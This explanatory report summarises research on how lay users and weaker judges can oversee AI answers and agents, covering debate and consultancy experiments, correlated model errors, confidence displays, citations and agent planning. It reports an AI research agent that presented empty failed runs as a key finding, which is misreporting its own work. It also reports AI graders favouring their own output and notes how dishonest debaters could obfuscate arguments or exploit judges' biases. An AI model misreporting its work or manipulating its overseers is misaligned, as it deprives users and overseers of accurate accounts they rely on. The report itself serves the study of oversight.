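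Results from legal review are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who reviewed cases in which a plaintiff asks to win because the defendant never responded. Without help, reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement they had to check. With its help, they were more accurate than the AI on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that unassisted reviewers would have avoided. One likely reason for the better results is that the work was divided into separate requirements, which gave reviewers something definite to check each time, whereas the people who questioned GPT-3.5 about surgery had only its word to rely on.

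### From short questions to an agent's work

Most of these experiments used short questions with a known answer, usually one of two or four options. In its work, an agent makes many decisions that nobody listed as questions, such as which receipts to leave out, and a user can't ask about a decision she doesn't know the agent made.

Short exam questions may also make lay people look worse than they are, because the questions don't draw on what a user knows about her own case. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) tests a form of sandwiching that uses this knowledge. A user without software expertise asks a model for a product requirements document, which describes what new software should do. She knows what she wants but can't specify it fully or reliably check the result, which is much closer to the business owner's problem with her lawyer than an exam question is. Experts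 then evaluate the document, and the researchers measure how far her supervision falls short of an expert's.

Longer work is harder to score. Researchers can mark thousands of exam answers automatically, but someone has to read a legal brief, and two lawyers may disagree about it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this difficulty also affects oversight methods, since most of them divide a hard task into smaller parts and assume that one person can judge each part correctly. Some parts will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. According to the paper, dividing the task is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

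Dividing a task into parts can also leave out the question the task was meant to answer. In the study with GPT-5-mini, the model split questions into an average of about nine parts and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, but did not improve it on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. In those cases, the parts covered the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and the model never asked anyone whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. A user who lets an agent write her checklist could miss the most important question in the same way.

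Some work may be too broad for any one expert to score. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how often an AI is right without a full set of correct answers, using enough judgments from specialists who can only rule answers out. A heart specialist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't the heart. The estimate would help a developer decide whether to trust a system in general, but a user can't learn from it whether the answer she received is wrong.

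Developers don't seem to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that no leading AI company has documented using such an oversight method in production. It also reports no known research on how people could supervise the large volumes of code and experiments that AI now produces.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, a taxpayer today can still call an accountant. If an hour of questioning the AI leaves her with two contradictory answers about a deduction, she can ask the accountant which one is right.

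## Does a second AI that argues or criticises help a non-expert judge?

A lay user who has no accountant can ask a second AI what is wrong with the first one's answer. If she questions only the first AI, she has to think of objections herself. A second AI can raise them for her, and she then has to decide whether they are sound.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a method of oversight where two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it.

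### Why a flaw is easier to check than to find

A critic can save a non-expert time by pointing out where an error is. Suppose a brief cites 40 cases and a later court has overruled one of them. At ten minutes per case, a litigant would need almost seven hours to check them all, but only ten minutes if a critic names the overruled case. Debate also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honest debaters should usually win, and developers could use the judges' verdicts to train AIs to be honest.

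A second AI may not help if the judge wouldn't recognise a flaw even when the AI pointed it out. A dishonest debater may also make an argument too complicated for the judge to evaluate, which theorists call an obfuscated argument. Or it may learn which biases sway the judge and exploit them.

### One question, argued two ways

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about American aviation policy in the 1970s was true. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The other was that the country paid for exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

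In the debate, the judge first chooses a statement and rates her confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then write up to 100 words each, at the same time. The copy defending the ban wrote that Concorde, a British-French jet, began commercial service in 1976, and that a 1973 American ban had kept it off profitable routes across the country. The other wrote that the research had failed, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each copy has two more turns to respond to the other before the judge chooses again.

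She doesn't need to know any aviation policy to see that much depends on whether Concorde carried passengers. In practice she could look that up in a minute, but the experiment's participants had to answer without outside sources.

In the consultancy, the judge questions only one of the two for three rounds. A consultant assigned the false statement could talk about research budgets and never mention Concorde. The judge could ask whether any airline had flown such a plane, but only if she thought of it.

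The "true" statement is also debatable, because the ban came three years before Concorde entered service, when there may not have been a market to constrain. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialist checked them.

### Early success with a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate about a story that the judge had not read. The debaters could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and also hid the text from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% with neither the text nor a debate.

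A lay user usually has the pension documents but doesn't understand them, whereas these judges would have understood the story if they had been allowed to read it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that the advantage of debate shrank in studies where judges could see the text, which suggests that the debaters had helped partly by finding the relevant passages.

Researchers at New York University wanted to test debate with judges who lacked a skill the AIs had. They asked people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, and had AIs argue for the answers. They ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, then dropped the project because the models could not argue competently for the wrong answer on easy questions and made too many mistakes on both sides of harder ones. Judges did so well even with a single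 consultant that the experiment could not represent an AI capable of fooling them.

This was a failure to set up the test, so it provides little evidence about whether debate works. The judges also made little use of their only independent check, a search engine, visiting fewer than one website on average.

### Debate with people who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues recruited people online and had each judge one of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as 3D-printed organs, quantum computers and images of black holes. They analysed 507 participants, spread over five versions of the experiment. About half started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

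| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4% | 73.4% |

The consultant made people much more confident without making them more accurate. In the debate, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the opposite. If all 92 had guessed again, about 27 would have switched to the right answer and 19 to the wrong one, so the arguments probably helped.

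The two groups ended only nine percentage points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people. Among those who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most of them still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

Participants would also have done much better by asking an AI directly. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, answered about 85% of the questions correctly before it saw any debate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the AI's direct answer, and the experiment imitated this by making one debater argue for a false claim. A taxpayer whose chatbot is trying to help her would be less accurate if she judged a staged debate instead of using the chatbot's answer.

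Combining several people's verdicts helped somewhat. The majority answer among three people who had read the same debate was right 62.5% of the time, and giving more weight to confident people raised this to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not help, as accuracy in those groups went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the score of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

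### A critic who may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers an explanation for such mixed results. It had one AI propose a solution and argue for it, a critic that could agree or disagree, and a weaker AI that judged whether the solution was right. This format is closer to what a lay user would want, because neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, which a computer could score.

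The study tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge. In three of them, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with using the proposer alone. In the other two, it made no difference. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected right ones about as often as before. In the deference test's terms, the critic helped judges catch a larger share of errors without spoiling more right answers.

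Criticism helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was about as good as the judge at this. Those judges also did far less checking of their own once they had the criticism, and summarised the critic's disagreement as if it were evidence.

Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit and used fewer resources than a full debate. The two conditions are a well-supported guess, since the evidence comes from only five pairings, all on code and logic, and human judges might behave differently.

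A lay user easily meets the first condition, since most chatbots know more tax law than she does. The second is harder to meet. She can look up an objection that a court has overruled a case, but when the objection is that a pension plan's growth rate is too high, she has only one AI's word against another's. She should therefore ask the critic for the page, rule or figure behind each objection, and give little weight to any she can't trace. Earlier studies of AI-written critiques found that critics also invent faults.

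In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, the legal reviewers who had AI help could meet the second condition because they had the case files. But they had only ten minutes per case, and the software counted any requirement they did not reach as satisfied, so the AI may have helped partly by saving them time.

### Evidence without the verdict

A critic can also show the user what it found and leave the conclusion to them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. People recruited online, who had no special training in fact-checking, and an AI that could search the web both judged whether each sentence was accurate.

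The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The majority view of several people was right 80.6% of the time. Having people review everything and overrule the AI would have made the results worse.

The researchers instead divided sentences between people and the AI according to the AI's confidence. The AI researched each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. People decided the sentences where this share was 62% or less. On these 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% because people decided only the group of sentences on which they were more accurate than the AI.

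Jain and colleagues then showed different raters different parts of the AI's research on these difficult sentences, ranging from search results alone to the full reasoning, verdict and confidence. Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict were 84% to 86% accurate when the AI was right but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

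Only one display made raters more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. It showed search results and selected quotations from web pages, with no reasoning or verdict. Raters who saw it were 79.3% accurate when the AI was right and 64.0% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 71.3% and 61.5% for unaided raters. A display modelled on debate, with one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt. The raters may have ignored it. The opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' study also made no clear difference to overall accuracy.

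The combined accuracy of people and AI reached 91.3% with a majority vote among people who saw the quotations. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the difficult sentences.

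A lay user can imitate the helpful display by asking a chatbot for quotations for and against a claim, but no conclusion. She should then check the quotations against the source pages, because an ordinary chatbot can misquote them, whereas DeepMind's software guaranteed that they matched. She may also benefit for longer than the practised raters did, since few people check enough tax rules to get good at it.

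### Asking another chatbot

People already ask several chatbots the same question, as some of the Reddit users with legal problems did, and feel reassured when the answers match. But matching answers are weaker evidence that the answers are right if the models make the same mistakes.

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. When both were wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time. Only about 0.4% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong, so agreement would be excellent evidence that an answer was right.

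Now suppose that each model is wrong 10% of the time, and that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. If they choose the same wrong option in 87% of those shared errors, they would agree on the right answer for 85% of the questions and on a wrong one for about 4.4%. About 5% of their agreed answers would then be wrong, or about 7% if the second model shared 80% of the first one's errors. The user would learn little from asking both, because agreement would lower the chance of error only from 10% to about 5% or 7%.

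The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with about 75% for the average model, so the vote would help someone who didn't know which model to choose. But four of the models did better than the vote, and the best scored 90.5%.

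For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a user who consulted them all couldn't reliably identify it by counting votes.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes in other subjects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on general exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

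Choosing a second chatbot from another company helps only a little. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on another. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. As chatbots improve, they will disagree less often, and a growing share of their remaining mistakes may be ones they all make.

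Agreement can still be informative if someone has measured how often agreeing answers are correct. When DeepMind's fact-checker gave consistent answers across 50 attempts, it was usually right, but the researchers knew this only because they had correct answers to compare with. A taxpayer who gets two matching replies has no record of how often such replies are right.

A non-expert will learn more by asking the second chatbot for the strongest objection to the first one's answer than by asking whether it agrees. The objection gives them a specific claim, which they still need to look up. In a sample of the longer answers that Manrique and colleagues collected, only about half of the legal provisions cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist.

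### When an AI grades AI work

Shared errors also make AIs lenient reviewers. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. A marker that had made the same mistake counted the wrong answer as right, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

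In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A user who asks an agent to choose between its plan and her accountant's should therefore expect it to favour its own.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set the limit on the length of their replies too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It should have caught this error in its own work, but it presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A supervisor with no training in AI research could have asked to see a few of the failed replies and would have found them empty.

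## Do shown confidence levels and sources help users spot errors?

A user who has heard a second AI's objections still has to decide which claims to look up. To help with this, many assistants show how sure they are or attach sources. A confidence level can help her find the weak parts of an answer, but only if it tends to be lower where the answer is wrong and she acts on it.

### What calibration means

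Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose an assistant answers 100 tax questions and says it is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of the other 50. It is well calibrated if 45 of the first group and 30 of the second are right. If only 35 of the first group are right, the assistant is 90% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. Researchers often average the gaps at each confidence level, weighted by the number of answers, and call the result the expected calibration error. Here the gap is 20 points for half of the answers and zero for the rest, so the error is 10 points.

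Good calibration alone isn't enough to show a user which answers to check. An assistant that reports 75% confidence in every answer and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence level. The user also needs discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence level than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the confidence levels are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

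### What the model computes and what the user hears

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might produce, and researchers can sometimes read these probabilities. The model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. The user forms her own impression from what she reads. The probabilities, the stated confidence and the user's impression may not match.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They showed 122 Americans answers from three older models, with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on discrimination, a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The participants,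 who couldn't see those probabilities, scored only 59% to 60%. On multiple-choice questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that varied in length and in how sure the model sounded. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation said "I am sure" than when it said "I am not sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

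Participants could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know the right one. When they rejected the model's answer, their own answers were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time. A warning is therefore most useful to a lay user who can look up the answer or ask someone.

The confidence figure a user sees also depends on how the software obtained it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) compared three confidence signals for the same 554 moves by GPT-4.1 in a puzzle. Asking the model separately what it believed gave the best combination of calibration and discrimination. A user who sees "85% sure" usually can't tell which method produced the number. Ibrahim and colleagues say that reliable confidence estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier prediction systems.

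### Doubt in words

Designers can express doubt as a number, a graphic or a phrase, and *U-Lens* (2026) notes that phrases matter especially in chatbots, which people already use through language. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's", less than the 68% for "I would answer it's", which makes no claim about certainty.

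Kim, Liao and colleagues (*I'm Not Sure, But…*, 2024) tested whether an AI's expressions of doubt help people reach the right answer. They gave 404 online workers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong on half the questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

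| Share of final answers that were right | All questions | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, users' accuracy rose significantly, mostly on questions the AI got wrong, but users also became less willing to use the system again. Impersonal expressions of doubt had a smaller effect on accuracy, which could be due to chance.

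The researchers attached doubt to right and wrong answers at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. But people who saw it also seemed to do better on the wrong answers that came without it. They got 43.6% of those questions right, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. Part of the benefit may therefore come from a general reminder that the AI can be wrong, and doubt that matched the AI's actual reliability might help more.

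The AI in this experiment was also wrong unusually often. At the rates in the table, people whose AI expressed no doubt would be more accurate than the AI alone only if it was right less than about 74% of the time. For people whose AI expressed doubt in the first person, that limit rises to about 83%. If the AI was right 95% of the time, both groups would do better to accept every answer.

### Colour and scores

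Highlighting the particular figures an AI tool is less sure of can help users spot errors. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 online workers to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. On the third pair, the AI search tool's first reply often gave the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. Of the people who saw plain text, 26% chose correctly. A second group saw figures in red if the tool's internal probability for them was 50% or less, and 53% chose correctly. A third group also saw the other figures in green, and 58% chose correctly. Most people with highlighting searched at least twice, while most of the others decided after one search.

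The researchers chose a question on which the model was likely to be both wrong and unsure. They also gave the model the correct measurements for any later search, so asking again would produce the right answer. The experiment shows that people act on a well-placed warning, but it can't show how often a model's warnings would be well placed.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), a later test with less convenient errors, found that showing uncertainty did not improve accuracy. The participants, 192 Americans with degrees but no medical job, saw hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw uncertain words shaded red. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 64.8% with these displays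 and 65.7% without them.

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%. The diagram made people check less. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no scores, and searched the web less. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the scores were too overconfident to help. Word-level scores can also mislead because they measure how likely the model was to choose a particular word. "Fee" might get a low score because "charge" would also fit, while the wrong amount gets a high one. The car experiment may have avoided this problem by highlighting only numbers.

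### When a source makes a wrong answer look right

Users can check an AI's answer against its sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues studied how 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries used sources in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that searches medical guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own.

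Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. To find out when they were right to change their minds, Chanda and colleagues used two measures:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the physician started out wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician adopted the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the physician started out right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

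When the AI was right, the physicians adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases. When it was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 64.6%. Ideally both rates would be 100%. Both depended heavily on whether the physicians thought at least one passage supported the AI. They adopted its right answers in 76.9% of cases with apparent support and 34.0% without. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 92.0% of cases without apparent support but only 34.8% (8 of 23) with it.

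The raters' judgments of support were still useful. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% where they did not, so its error rate was about five times as high in the second group. The risk came from passages that covered the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to answer the question.

The figures for resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The physicians also judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more likely both to see support in them and to switch. The study therefore can't prove that the citations caused the switching. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, and reconsidering alone might also have improved accuracy. With CORA's help, the physicians did no better than CORA alone.

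These were experts reading about their own field, with the relevant sentences highlighted. Lay users will probably find it harder to tell whether a passage proves the claim or is only on the same subject. They also seldom start with a right answer they could defend. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier research in which citations raised non-experts' trust even when researchers had picked the citations at random.

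Sources can also expose errors. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when sources accompanied them. This is compatible with the physician study, since a source can contradict one wrong answer and appear to support another. A lay user can ask which sentence in the source would have to change if the claim were false. Suppose an agent tells her she can withdraw her pension at 57 and links to a page that describes withdrawals without giving an age. No sentence on the page would have to change, so the page doesn't support the claim.

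### Why most explanations fail

The same experiment found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, although people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contained inconsistencies. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting its answers. Explaining the AI's uncertainty may not help either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), it changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

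Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people don't check them.

In one study, participants solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The drawn route reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, because checking whether the route crossed a wall was much easier there than solving the maze. Further experiments found less overreliance when explanations took less effort to understand and when participants earned more for right answers.

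The drawn route always revealed the error, but a chatbot can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Explanations therefore need to point to something the user can check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that explanations citing specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%.

A list of the receipts behind a total is useful to a taxpayer because she can add them up. A paragraph on why the law allows a deduction is much less useful, since judging it takes the same knowledge as judging the deduction. Similarly, a display of an agent's steps helps her more when she can check the steps without that knowledge.

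### Answering before the AI does

Interfaces can also make people think before they accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online workers to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a pictured meal with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one version of this display added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

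Together, the three designs that interrupted people reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately. They didn't eliminate it, and according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also made people accept fewer correct suggestions. People gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, so the designs may do least for users already inclined to defer. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

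Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always prevent mistakes by experts either. The dermatology physicians had to do this and still abandoned correct answers. A lay user may not have an answer to a legal or tax question, but before reading the AI's work she can write down facts she knows, such as her total income or the date she needs her savings. If the AI's work doesn't match them, she has a specific discrepancy to look into.

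### Which claims to check first

A user with limited time can rank the claims in an answer by a simple formula:

priority = (chance that the claim is wrong × cost if it is wrong) / cost of checking it

The numerator is the average loss that a check can prevent. Dividing it by the time the check takes gives the saving per minute. She does the checks in order from the highest saving per minute to the lowest, although she may have to skip a long one that doesn't fit into the time left.

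Suppose a saver has 45 minutes to check three claims in an agent's pension plan. All the figures are invented.

| Claim | Chance of error | Cost of error | Time to check | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fund charges 0.2% a year | 5% | $4,000 | 5 minutes, on the fact sheet | $40 |
| Her employer matches her contributions up to 5% of salary | 10% | $9,000 | 30 minutes, by calling payroll | $30 |
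| She can withdraw the money at 57 | 20% | $3,000 | 40 minutes, in the scheme's rules | $15 |

She should check the fund's fee and the employer's contribution. Together, these checks take 35 minutes and prevent an average loss of $1,100. The withdrawal age is the claim most likely to be wrong, but it is last in the order of checks because an error there would cost less and checking it takes longer.

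This assumes that a check always finds the error. If it would find only half of such errors, its priority is halved. If she has no way to judge a claim, such as an assumed growth rate, checking it herself has a priority of zero. She could pay an adviser to check it, which would add the fee to the cost.

The ranking can fail if a badly calibrated AI estimates the chances of error. Suppose the agent says it is 98% sure about the employer's contribution, but such claims are wrong 10% of the time. The saver would calculate a saving of only $6 a minute and check the withdrawal age instead. She would spend all 45 minutes to prevent an average loss of $800, and the most costly error would go unchecked. Overconfidence does less damage if it affects every claim equally. If the agent reported half the true chance of error for every claim, the ranking would stay the same, but she might stop checking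 too soon.

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated AI if they get quick feedback, though people making decisions about their savings seldom do. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were right, and told them the result after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. But when high confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

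If she has no record of how often the agent's confident claims turn out to be right, she can ignore its confidence and rank each claim by the harm an error would cause divided by the effort of checking it. In this example, that puts the three claims in the right order. She can move a claim up the list if it has no source or if its source doesn't state it.

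## Can users direct an agent and catch its mistakes while it works?

A user who ranks the claims in a finished plan is checking decisions the agent has already made. She can also influence those decisions earlier, by giving instructions and by stepping in while the agent works.

Even a small errand involves many such decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people asked an agent how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. The aquarium's prices vary by day and are different for Washington State residents. The question includes neither the days of the visits nor where the family lives, so the agent has to ask or assume.

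### What users leave out

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot to see how much people without legal training leave out when they describe a case. Sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read the claims and facts of a real civil case for two minutes. The researchers then hid the material, and the participants wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether a court would support their claims.

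The law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered key to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%. The others' messages were only about 10% shorter, so length explains at most part of the gap. But the students were recalling someone else's case. A real plaintiff remembers her own case much better, but she also has far more facts to choose from.

An assistant could make up for these gaps by asking questions. In a second pilot, the researchers gave three advanced models accounts with key facts missing. The models mentioned missing information in only 4.2% to 7.3% of their replies, and predicted the verdict outright in 34.4% to 41.3%.

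In the main experiment, the researchers used 432 Chinese civil judgments and told ten models to ask for missing facts, one question at a time. An AI playing the client answered only what they asked. The questions generally improved the models' predictions, but the models still did 23.84% worse on average than when they had the complete account from the start. When required to ask a question, even the best model asked a useful one within two attempts in only 74% of cases. Lay users should tell an agent to ask them questions before it starts, but they can't assume that it will ask the right ones.

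### Turning a vague aim into small decisions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, which tested how a non-expert can commission software, offers a more systematic way to ask. Suppose she wants a website for sharing recipes. The method works as follows:

1. The agent turns her request into a tree of topics, such as the site's main functions and its design, and divides each into smaller ones.
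2. It takes the first unsettled topic and asks closed questions, which she answers by choosing or ranking options. She can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care.
3. It condenses her answers into a short preference and adds it to a running record.
4. It revises the remaining topics to fit the record. If she wants only members to post recipes, for example, it might add a question about how people join.
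5. When no topics are left, it writes the requirements document from the record.

The researchers tested the method on 37 cases based on real websites. They compared it with asking for the document directly and with an ordinary conversation, and scored each document by the share of the website's requirements it met.

| Model that wrote the document | No conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of small decisions |
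|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline figure is a 54% improvement over an ordinary conversation with Gemini, which did worse than asking Gemini for the document directly. Compared with asking directly, the method gained nine percentage points with Gemini but only two with Claude.

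An AI also played the user in these tests, and it could consult the full list of requirements. A real person may have no opinion on many of the questions, or may change her mind when she sees the result. In an encouraging test with only one real non-expert and ten cases, the documents met more of the requirements as the person answered more questions.

People can easily answer a closed question without understanding the choice. A saver might choose between a pension forecast in today's money and one in future money without knowing the difference. "Don't know" would be a more useful answer, because it shows that someone else has to make the decision. The researchers warn that the method can build on an early misunderstanding, and say it isn't meant for safety-critical work that needs an expert's oversight.

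### Editing the plan

Many agents write out a plan before they start, which gives the user another chance to correct them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight and making a credit card payment. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulated environment. The researchers varied whether people could take part in the planning, the execution or both.

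Participants fixed some flawed plans and execution errors, which improved the results. But in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. Taking part also required more mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions.

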